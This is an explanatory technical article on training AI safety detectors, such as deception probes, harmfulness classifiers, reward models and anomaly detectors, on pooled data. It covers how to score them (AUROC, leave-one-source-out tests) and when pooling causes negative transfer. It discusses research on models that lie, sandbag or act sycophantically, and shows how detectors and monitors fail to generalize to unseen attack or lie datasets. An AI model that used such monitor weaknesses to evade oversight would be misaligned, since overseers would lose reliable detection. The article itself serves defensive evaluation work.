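# When Training on Pooled Data Helps or Hurts AI Safety Detectors

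## Safety detectors and the choice to pool their training data

Safety detectors are machine-learning models that score an AI system's text, internal activity or behaviour for something unwanted, such as a lie, a harmful request, a poor answer or something unusual. Developers train them on examples, usually from several sources. A team trying to catch a language model lying may have six datasets of lies, in which models play dishonest characters, hide an ability or agree with a user's mistake. A team scoring the quality of answers may have forty datasets of human preferences. Each team can pool all its data to train one detector, or train several detectors on narrower data.

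Both numbers are realistic. Liars' Bench, a public benchmark for lie detectors, covers six scenarios (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered preference data, pairs of better and worse answers, from more than 40 public sources.

A *source* is one dataset with its own way of collecting and labelling examples. Two sources can share all their inputs and differ only in their labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use about 155,000 pairs of chatbot answers, first with votes from visitors to the website Arena and then with labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. A *domain* is a kind of situation in which the detector has to work, such as medical questions, or sycophantic lies, in which a model drops the answer it believes in order to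 agree with the user. One domain may have several sources, as when two laboratories each build a dataset of sycophantic lies. *Pooling* means training one detector on the combined examples of several sources, such as a single lie detector on all six datasets. A *specialist* is a detector for only one source or domain, such as one trained only to detect sycophantic lies.

A pooled detector may work in the domains its training data covered (seen domains) and still fail in domains the data left out (unseen domains). Teams may reasonably choose different designs depending on whether they know exactly which lies they want to detect, and so care mostly about seen domains, or expect lies they can't specify in advance, and so care about unseen domains.

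### Four kinds of detector

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers mostly use these numbers to train chatbots, but a low number also flags a poor answer. Nobody supplies the numbers as labels. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, see two responses to one prompt and mark the one they prefer. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For one pair, the loss is

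loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one, r the model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score the same, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only the difference counts, adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. No training pair compares answers to different prompts either, so a 3 for a medical answer and a 1 for a poem need not mean that the medical answer is the better piece of work.

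A harmfulness classifier takes a user's request or an assistant's response and outputs a verdict or a probability, often with a category of harm. The label for each text shows whether it breaks a written content policy. Qwen3Guard, a family of such classifiers, has three verdicts: "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses "controversial" for responses that are not explicitly harmful but could become risky in some contexts or for some audiences.

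A deception probe takes a language model's internal activations as it answers and outputs a score for how deceptive the answer looks. Its training examples are labeled honest or deceptive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie: a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. This definition makes labels hard to produce, because somebody has to establish what the model believes.

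Some probes are also harmfulness classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The language model computes its activations anyway, and the probe is a very small classifier that runs on them.

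Anomaly detectors learn from normal data only, because labelled anomalies are usually scarce and seldom represent every kind of anomaly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. The detector models the normal data and flags points to which the model assigns low probability. If p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal data at x, the anomalies are the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ.

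Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, apply this to language models that they fine-tuned to answer correctly when a name like "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when a name like "Bob" appears. One of their detectors sees activations from easy Alice questions, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a new activation vector x by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

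D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the normal data vary little. Such a detector needs no examples of bad behaviour, but someone has to vouch that the training data are normal, which amounts to one label for the whole dataset.

### How a linear probe learns

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation vector x for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, that vector has 8,192 entries. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b. To score a response, the probe takes the dot product of w with each token's x, averages the results over the tokens, adds b and applies the sigmoid function σ to get a probability p.

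Training the probe requires responses, each with a label ℓ, such as 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. A standard optimiser adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p), summed over the examples. This is ordinary logistic regression with activations as inputs, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a response's activations lie along it.

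What the direction captures depends on the examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used a method of contrasting instructions that goes back to Zou and colleagues (2023), and many later deception probes build on it. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, researchers take a simple statement of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and present it twice as if the model had written it. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers record the activations on the statement's tokens, except the last five. This leaves "The blue whale is the", without "largest", so the probe cannot succeed by checking the fact. They then fit a logistic regression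 to distinguish the honest copy from the deceptive one.

The words of the statement are identical in the two copies, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. With this control, the label records which instruction the model received, not whether it said anything false. Natarajan and colleagues take the probe to capture an intent to deceive, but in principle it could use anything else that the word "deceptive" changes in the activations.

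### Thresholds and AUROC

A system needs a *decision threshold*, the value above which it acts, to turn a score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.8, a monitor flags a response that scores 0.85 and passes one that scores 0.75. Builders choose the threshold based on the errors they can tolerate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimised a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for harmless traffic.

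*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks examples, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC because accuracy would penalise a detector that ranks well but has a badly placed threshold. However, a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, and a detector that ranks well within each of two domains can rank badly once their examples are mixed. The usual measure for reward models is closely related to AUROC. It is the share of test pairs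 in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

### How sources differ

Statisticians call a change in data between training and use "dataset shift". The vocabulary they use for it can also describe differences between two sources within one training set.

Sources can differ in their inputs. The instruction-pair recipe uses single sentences on topics such as whales, while Hopkins and colleagues' data on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, include chess positions and threats of shutdown. If the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, the difference is called covariate shift. In principle, one rule could then work for both sources, provided the detector is flexible enough to express it.

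Pooled datasets can also differ in how common positives are. For every model Hopkins and colleagues tested, more than 76% of responses in the sandbagging scenarios were lies, compared with less than about 32% in the sycophancy scenarios. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls such a difference prior probability shift if only the proportion changes, and lies and honest answers each look the same as before. It corrects for the shift by adjusting the predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem, which requires knowing the new proportion.

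The most awkward difference between datasets is what their labels mean. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the category definitions of 17 safety taxonomies. The self-harm category in Llama Guard, Meta's family of harmfulness classifiers, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, while the one in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covers language related to physical acts of hurting oneself. A kind reply that helps a user through the urge to cut themselves would fall under Azure's definition but not Llama Guard's. Labels for lies also vary with how they are assigned. Hopkins and colleagues first compared a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Many of the disputed cases involved sycophancy, where a changed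 answer may be a lie or random variation. Preference labels vary in meaning too, because they also reflect the annotators' instructions, expertise, fatigue and values, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out.

When two sources define a label differently, more data cannot resolve the conflict. If 300 examples from one source label an input 1 and 100 examples from another label the same input 0, the output that minimises the cross-entropy loss is 0.75, which matches neither source's label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this kind of change concept shift and ranks it as the hardest, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. Developers can resolve the conflict by telling the detector which definition applies or by relabelling the data.

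### What pooling may gain and lose

The simplest reason to pool data is to get more examples. The fact datasets of Natarajan and colleagues hold about 200 statements each, or about 400 examples, because each statement is used with both instructions. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights. With so many more weights than examples, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the data don't show which one to choose. Adding data from other sources rules out some of these directions.

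Pooling might also favour features that hold in every domain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model's activations contain truth directions of varying generality, from those valid in all domains to those valid in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain may learn a mixture of them. Training on many domains at once should then favour the general directions, because a cue that works only for sycophancy does not help on the other five datasets. If so, the pooled detector might catch kinds of lies that are missing from its training data, which adding more examples of familiar lies would not by itself ensure.

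Pooling could instead produce an averaged, weaker rule, because a linear probe can use only one direction. If sycophantic lies differ from honest answers by two standard deviations along one axis, and sandbagging differs by the same amount along a perpendicular axis, a specialist probe for either would reach an AUROC of 0.92, assuming normally distributed noise. The pooled probe has to point halfway between the axes, where it gets only 71% of the separation in each domain, and its AUROC in each drops to 0.84. Adding the second source has made the detector worse at its original job, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. A larger model that can recognise the domain and switch rules might avoid this compromise, so the concern applies mostly to simple detectors.

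Pooling may also create misleading cues, features that predict the label in the training data but not where the detector is used. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in medical imaging. Images carry traces of the hospital that made them, so if a disease is more common in one hospital's data, a model can learn to predict the disease by recognising the hospital. The same can happen with lie datasets. When a pool combines a chess source in which most answers are lies with a sycophancy source in which few are, a detector can reduce its training loss by treating chess as a sign of lying. A detector trained only on chess would not learn this cue, because all its examples, honest or not, are about chess. Giving each source the same share of lies removes the cue in this simple case, but Compton and colleagues warn that balancing the data is not always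 effective.

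## Scoring a detector within each domain and across all of them

Two teams can test the same detectors on the same data and disagree about whether training on pooled data helped, because they summarise the results differently. A *per-domain score* is an AUROC computed within one domain. A *pooled score* is an AUROC computed on the test examples of all domains mixed together. A detector can do well on either score and poorly on the other.

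### How the two scores come apart

Suppose a chess source and a sycophancy source each hold 1,000 answers, and 80% of the chess answers and 20% of the sycophancy answers are lies. A detector gives every chess answer a score of 1 and every sycophancy answer a score of 0. All the scores within each source tie, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking, so both per-domain AUROCs are 0.50. When the sources are pooled, 80% of the lies come from the chess source and 80% of the honest answers come from the sycophancy source. A random lie therefore scores higher than a random honest answer in 64% of pairs, ties in 32% and scores lower in 4%, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The detector reaches 0.80 only by recognising the source, having learned nothing about lying.

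Pooled AUROC can also be lower than the AUROC within every source. Suppose honest answers score 0.1 and lies 0.3 in source A, while honest answers score 0.5 and lies 0.7 in source B. The AUROC within each source is 1.0. If the sources are equally large and half the answers in each are lies, a quarter of the pairs of a lie and an honest answer in the pooled data match a lie from A (0.3) with an honest answer from B (0.5). The detector ranks these pairs wrongly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75. No single threshold separates lies from honest answers in both sources. A threshold of 0.2 catches every lie but also flags every honest answer in B, while a threshold of 0.6 raises no false alarms but misses every lie in A.

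The shifted detector's pooled AUROC depends heavily on the proportion of lies in each source. If 80% of the answers in A were lies and 20% in B, it would be 0.36, far below the 0.80 of the detector that only recognises the source. With the proportions swapped, it would be 0.96, even though the detector ranks answers perfectly within each source in both cases.

Researchers on fairness worked out how to locate such faults. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, studied classifiers for toxic online comments, some of which had learned to associate words like "gay" with toxicity. They split the test data into a subgroup, such as comments that mention one identity, and a background of all other comments. They then compute three AUROCs:

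- Subgroup AUC compares positives and negatives within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value warns of false alarms in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value warns of misses in the subgroup.

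If source B is the subgroup, the shifted detector has a subgroup AUC of 1, a BNSP AUC of 1 and a BPSN AUC of 0. Together, these values show that the detector fails by scoring honest answers in B above lies in A.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show how such comparisons add up to the pooled score:

pooled AUROC = Σₐ Σ_b P(a | positive) · P(b | negative) · P(a positive from a outscores a negative from b)

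Here a and b each run over all the sources. The terms with a = b are the per-domain AUROCs, and the rest compare positives from one source with negatives from another. With six sources of equal size and class balance, only one positive-negative pair in six comes from a single source, so the pooled score mostly measures how well the detector ranks examples from different sources against each other.

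Cross-group gaps also occur in real data. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on American criminal records to rank defendants by how likely they were not to reoffend. The AUROC was similar within each group, at 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But the model ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend above white defendants who committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs, while it ranked white defendants who did not reoffend above Black defendants who committed a violent offence in 81%.

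### Which score to use

The *mean over domains* suits a team that will set a separate threshold in each domain or only compare examples within a domain. It weights rare and common domains equally, and gains in some domains can hide losses in others. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes that flag malicious prompts, and tried appending a short instruction to each prompt before reading the activations. An instruction to read the message carefully lowered the mean AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the AUROC from 83 to 63 points on a dataset of attempts to extract a password and raised it on two other datasets.

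The *worst domain* is a better guide when a failure anywhere is costly, or when an attacker can choose where to attack. However, it is a noisy number. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80 in each of six domains and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the lowest of the six will average about 0.76. A domain with unreliable labels may also come last for every detector, so it helps to compare the worst domain's score with what a specialist gets there. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for hate-speech detection, uses a compromise between the mean and the minimum, the power mean of the subgroup AUCs m₁ to m_N:

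M_p = ( (1/N) Σ mₛᵖ )^(1/p)

The power mean equals the ordinary mean when p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p becomes more negative. For AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the ordinary mean is 0.80 and the power mean with p = −5 is 0.67.

The *pooled score* is the right measure when one threshold will serve all domains and the test set has the same mix of domains, and of positives within them, as the traffic the detector will see. For example, the shifted detector's pooled AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.91 if 90% of the traffic comes from source A, because fewer pairs then contain one example from each source. In a real system where chess answers were more often lies, even recognising the source could be useful. But the share of lies in a research dataset usually reflects how somebody built it.

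*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) tests how often changing the mix of domains reverses which method scores higher. It uses saved scores from 35 methods for predicting when a language model's answer is wrong, and compares every pair of methods on four question-answering tasks. In 239 pairs, one method won on all four tasks, but in 66 of those, some mixture of the tasks put the loser ahead on pooled AUROC. That count depends on the correctness labels, which came from string matching. Of 62 reversals found in one half of the data, only 13 held up in the other half under all three ways of marking answers correct. In a similar test with an image classifier and four families of image corruption, all 15 consistent winners stayed ahead under every mixture. Reversals are therefore a real risk, but a method that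 wins in every domain often stays ahead on pooled data whatever the mix.

Rescaling can remove the problem. When Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within its task, all 66 reversals disappeared. This would also fix the shifted detector if the system can tell which domain each example comes from. But ranking discards information about which domains contain more positives. For example, if a perfect detector scores two sources of equal size, one with 80% lies and the other with 20%, converting its scores to ranks within each source would lower the pooled AUROC from 1.0 to 0.82.

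None of these numbers shows how a detector performs at the threshold a team will actually use. For that, teams report *recall*, the share of positives the detector flags, at a fixed *false-positive rate*, the share of negatives it flags. A rate of 1% is a common choice, which on a million harmless messages still means 10,000 false alarms. (F1, another popular score, combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and depends heavily on how common positives are. On the test data in Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 84%.)

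A detector's score depends on whether the team fixes the false-positive rate once for all domains or separately for each. The shifted detector catches all lies if each source has its own threshold, but only half of them if one threshold must keep false alarms near zero. Goehausen and Sousa apply a single threshold to 16 datasets of attacks on chatbots and ordinary prompts. They then find the threshold each dataset would need on its own for the same false-positive rate, and use the spread of these thresholds to judge whether a single one is reasonable. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that the best threshold for probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A single threshold would work badly on some of those datasets even if the probes ranked the examples within each one very well. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) recommends comparing groups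 at the threshold the policy uses, because AUROC weights thresholds differently for groups with different score distributions.

Many safety datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so an AUROC can't be computed on them alone. David and Fomin rank each dataset's attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts, which lets them score nine datasets instead of four. Like BNSP AUC, this compares text from different sources, so a detector could score well partly because the attack dataset looks unlike the harmless pool.

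### A comparison that isolates pooling

Even with a suitable score, comparing a pooled detector with a specialist mixes two effects, because the pooled detector has more training examples and most of them come from other sources. Separating these effects requires five detectors, all tested on the same held-out examples from the target source. The table uses invented scores and assumes six sources of lies, with 400 training examples each, and sycophancy as the target.

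| Detector | Training data | AUROC on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 400 sycophancy examples | 0.90 |
| Pooled, full size | 2,400 examples, 400 per source | 0.88 |
| Pooled, cut to size | 400 examples, about 67 per source | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-source-out | 2,000 examples from the other five sources | 0.70 |
| Baseline | None; a language model follows a written instruction | 0.65 |

Comparing a detector trained on the full-size pool with the specialist shows whether pooling helps in practice on a seen domain. Here pooling lowers the score by 0.02. The full pool contains every example the specialist had, so the drop is negative transfer. One possible cause is a cue that identifies which source an example came from.

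At equal size, replacing most of the sycophancy examples with other lies lowers the detector's score by 0.10. Growing this cut-down pool from 400 to 2,400 examples without changing its mix raises the score by 0.08. The net loss is only 0.02 because the larger pool makes up for most of the harm from using other lies, which are poor substitutes for sycophancy examples. If a team can collect more data, more sycophancy examples would probably help this detector more than a seventh kind of lie.

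In a *leave-one-source-out test*, researchers train a detector on all sources but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each source. The gap between this detector and one trained on the full pool, 0.18 in the table, measures how much the target source's own examples help. It slightly overstates the benefit because the detector trained without them also has a sixth fewer examples. Researchers can correct for this by cutting the full pool to 2,000 examples as well.

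Training on other kinds of lie adds 0.05 to the score for catching sycophancy, which is the leave-one-source-out detector's margin over a baseline model with no training on lies. Without that baseline, the detector's score of 0.70 could be mistaken for proof of transfer. A prompted baseline's results also depend heavily on its instruction. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether prompts were malicious, using four different instructions. Recall on indirect prompt injections, attacks hidden in material such as emails that a model processes for a user, ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. An instruction with three examples reached 46% recall at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 68% recall for a probe trained without the test dataset. On plainly harmful requests, Llama Guard caught 97% at a 3% false-positive rate, while the probe caught 64%. Whether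 the pooled probe beats the alternative therefore depends on both the domain and the baseline.

Medical statisticians call this test internal-external cross-validation, with hospitals, regions or studies in place of datasets. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* favors it over setting aside one group of hospitals for testing. Each hospital is held out in turn, which shows how much performance varies between hospitals, and the final model can still use all the data.

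*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests models that predict when a safety classifier has made a mistake. It holds out each of 13 datasets in turn and compares each model with the simplest baseline, assuming that the classifier is always right. In predicting Qwen3Guard's mistakes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples was on average 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, but it did better on only 6 of the 13 datasets, so someone with a new dataset could not count on an improvement.

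### Why random splits overstate performance on unseen sources

The most common way to test a pooled detector is to set aside a random fifth of all the examples. Every source then appears in both the training data and the test data, so anything the detector learned about a source, such as its formatting or how often its examples are positive, helps on the test as much as it did in training. A random split is therefore a reasonable test for seen domains if future examples will resemble the training sources, but a poor test for unseen domains.

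Fomin measured the difference with 18 datasets holding about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a pooled AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. Because Fomin chose which layer to probe partly by its results on the left-out datasets, the true gaps may be slightly larger.

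The loss varied widely between datasets. On one dataset of prompt injections, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test split to 69.1% when the probe was trained on none of that dataset. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The pooled AUROC was 0.912, but per-dataset AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.99 among the datasets with both kinds of prompt.

One possible explanation is that the detector only recognises which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contain either only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them is enough to know the label. They are also easy to recognise, since a classifier that Fomin trained on the probe's own inputs named the correct dataset 89% of the time. But this may not be the whole explanation, and Fomin does not claim to have found the cause. Fomin separately decomposed the activations into more interpretable features, and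 found that removing the 14 that depended most on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. A gap of 12.5 points in accuracy also remained across five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unseen datasets. Badly placed thresholds may account for part of that drop.

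The same inflation can occur within a single source. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on records of AI agents carrying out 80 tasks, some of them under attack. A detector given only metadata, such as which tools the agent used, had an AUROC of 0.90 with a random split and 0.64 when the test tasks were new. With the content of the tool calls, the figures were 0.99 and 0.89. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can memorise the tasks instead of learning to recognise attacks.

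Leaving out one source may not be enough either, because a domain can have several. Fomin's collection includes two datasets of plainly harmful requests. Accuracy on them averaged 71% when only one was left out of training and 45% when both were. For jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules, the same change lowered accuracy by only one point. A team that wants to know how a detector handles unseen domains should leave out every source of the domain and check for copies in the remaining data. Fomin found exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts, so a detector can train on some of the prompts in a left-out dataset.

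### Uncertainty with a handful of domains

A benchmark may have thousands of test examples and only six domains. For the question of whether pooling helps in general, the six matter more. Suppose a team computes the pooled detector's AUROC minus the specialist's in each of K domains. If the true difference varies between domains with standard deviation τ, and each measurement has noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the mean difference is

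√( (τ² + σ²) / K )

Adding test examples reduces σ but not τ. With six domains and a τ of 4 points, the standard error cannot fall below 1.6 points, however many examples each domain has.

Suppose the six differences are +3, +2, +4, −1, +5 and −7 points. Pooling improves the score in four domains and by 1 point on average. The 95% t-interval for the mean runs from about −4 to +6, so pooling could help or hurt on average. The 95% prediction interval for a single new domain is wider, from about −11 to +13. Both calculations treat the domains as a random sample of those the detector will meet. That assumption is optimistic, because researchers tend to pick domains that are easy to build datasets for.

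Many published intervals leave this variation out. Goehausen and Sousa resample examples within each of their 16 datasets, so their interval is fair for those datasets but gives no information about a new one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that resampling whole sources instead produces intervals that are too narrow when there are few sources. If each domain has only one source, the data cannot show how much results vary between sources in the same domain. The paper suggests borrowing an estimate of that variation from earlier evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual intervals are also unreliable for small test sets, and favours Bayesian methods, which extend more easily to examples that come in groups.

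The small number of domains also limits significance tests. David and Fomin point out that with nine datasets, the smallest two-sided p-value a Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce is 0.004. With five domains it is 0.06, so even if pooling improved results in all five, the test would not reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. They rely partly on their method having improved results in 22 of 27 combinations of dataset and language model. But those are the same nine datasets tested on three models, and if the method improves results on a dataset with one model, it may well do so with the others. With so few domains, listing the difference in each one is more informative than any p-value.

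## Predicting whether another source will help

A team can measure whether pooling helped once it has trained its detectors, and it can use theory to make a rough forecast before then. Adding a source reduces random error by providing more examples, but it adds systematic error if those examples don't match the target domain. The source helps if the reduction in random error is larger than the added systematic error.

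### Sample size against mismatch

The trade-off is easiest to calculate when a team only needs to estimate an average. Suppose it wants to know the average score of honest answers in a target domain. It has n₁ scores from that domain and n₂ from another source, where the true average is higher by D. Within each, scores have standard deviation s.

Using only the target scores gives an expected squared error of s²/n₁. Averaging all the scores reduces the random part of the error to s²/(n₁ + n₂), but pulls the estimate towards the other source by n₂D/(n₁ + n₂). The expected squared error is then

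s²/(n₁ + n₂) + ( n₂D/(n₁ + n₂) )²

where the first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Pooling is better if the sum is below s²/n₁. Subtracting s²/(n₁ + n₂) from both sides and dividing by (n₂/(n₁ + n₂))² turns this condition into

D² < s² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A team with more target data should accept less mismatch between sources. When s = 1, for example, pooling 50 target scores with 450 from the other source helps if the two averages differ by less than about 0.15. With 5,000 target scores and the same 450 from the other source, the limit falls to about 0.05.

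Enlarging the second source also makes the limit slightly stricter. With 50 target scores and unlimited data from elsewhere, the tolerable shift is 0.14. Near the limit, the amount of added data can determine whether pooling helps. If the shift D is 0.2, the target scores alone give a squared error of 0.020. Adding 17 scores from the other source lowers it to 0.0175, adding 50 brings it back to 0.020, and adding 450 raises it to 0.034. A team that compares only using all of the new source with using none of it would miss the amount that helps.

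In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers. Their simplest classifier places its threshold midway between the averages of two classes, so mismatched data shift the threshold just as they shift the average above. They also trained neural networks to tell birds from cats, adding rotated bird and cat images to a small set of upright ones. Slightly rotated images helped no matter how many they added. With rotations of 60° or 135°, adding a few images helped, but adding twenty for each upright image did harm. Adding sketches to a classifier's training photographs had a similar effect. The pattern became weaker or disappeared as the number of target images grew, because there was less random error for the added data to reduce. Not every mismatch causes this pattern. Adding ImageNet pictures to the training data of a classifier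 for CIFAR-10, another image collection, kept improving it, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 pictures did.

A probe has to estimate thousands of numbers instead of one, so pooling has more random error to remove. For a vector of p averages, each with noise s, pooling lowers the total squared error when ‖D‖² < p s² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where ‖D‖ is the length of the shift. With the 8,192 entries of a Llama 3.3 70B activation, and 50 target and 450 other examples, the shift can be up to 13.5 times s, compared with 0.15 times s for a single average. However, this condition treats errors in all directions alike, while errors in the directions that separate lies from honest answers hurt a probe most.

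### A bound on error in the target domain

In practice nobody knows D, and a classifier is more complicated than an average. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a more general result. Let H be the set of rules a learner can choose from, such as all linear probes. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the share of examples that a rule h gets wrong in the source domain S and the target domain T. Then for every rule in H,

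ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

When a team estimates d from a finite sample, the bound gains a fourth term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The first term, the rule's error on the source, is the one that training reduces.

The second term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. If two rules almost always agree on the source but often disagree on the target, source data can't show which is right on the target. Measuring d requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more accurate the classifier is, the further apart they take the domains to be.

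The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), that any single rule h in H can reach.

A rule can err on a target example only if the best joint rule also errs there or the two rules disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ d more often than on the source, where they can disagree on an example only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and the ½ d term proves the bound.

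Label conflict raises λ. Suppose two sources contain the same texts but give opposite labels to 20% of them. Every rule is wrong about each of those texts in one source or the other, so λ is at least 0.20, and more data from either source won't lower it. Because the texts are identical, d is zero, and a team that compared only the texts would conclude that the sources match perfectly. Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, a team with enough of those labels to estimate it well would not need the other source.

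The bound is an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that a source will do harm. It is often too loose to give useful numbers. One experiment classified product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. The distance to book and DVD reviews was above one half, so the bound allowed errors worse than guessing. The bound still ranked the sources correctly, since reviews of more distant products produced higher errors.

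A second version of the bound covers training on both domains at once, with an adjustable weight on each. Let A be the total mismatch (½ d plus λ plus the sampling term) and v a measure of how flexible the rules are. Once the team has more than v/A² target examples, the bound is lowest when the source data is ignored, even if there is an infinite amount of it. With values close to those for the product reviews, v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, this cut-off is about 3,130 examples. The pooling inequality has a similar limit with unlimited source data, n₁ < s²/D², which is also random error divided by squared mismatch. But the inequality assumes that every example counts equally. With the best possible weighting, the other source would always improve the estimate of an average a little, so the sharp cut-off comes from the bound and may not hold for the error itself.

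### Defining negative transfer

All these comparisons are between one method with the extra data and the same method without it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, make this the formal definition. For a learning algorithm A, source data S and target data T, negative transfer occurs when

R_T( A(S, T) ) > R_T( A(∅, T) )

where R_T is the expected loss in the target domain and ∅ means no source data. The definition has to fix the algorithm. If it compared the best possible algorithm with source data to the best possible one without, negative transfer could never occur, since an algorithm is free to ignore the source. Comparing a pooled neural network with a specialist linear probe would be misleading in a different way, because the difference in scores could come from the type of model.

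Wang and colleagues tested a network that learns features from which a second network cannot distinguish source data from target data. The target was a set of digital SLR photographs of 31 kinds of object. The sources were webcam photographs and Amazon product pictures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each source added, depending on how much of the target training data had labels.

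| Target training data with labels | Gain from webcam source | Gain from Amazon source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 73.7 |
| 10% | 48.7 | 28.4 |
| 30% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 11.7 | −4.6 |

The same Amazon pictures went from very useful to harmful only because the network did better without them as it got more labels. Without them, it reached 50% accuracy with 10% of the labels and 89% with half. The first row is weak evidence about the sources, since a network with no labels can only guess.

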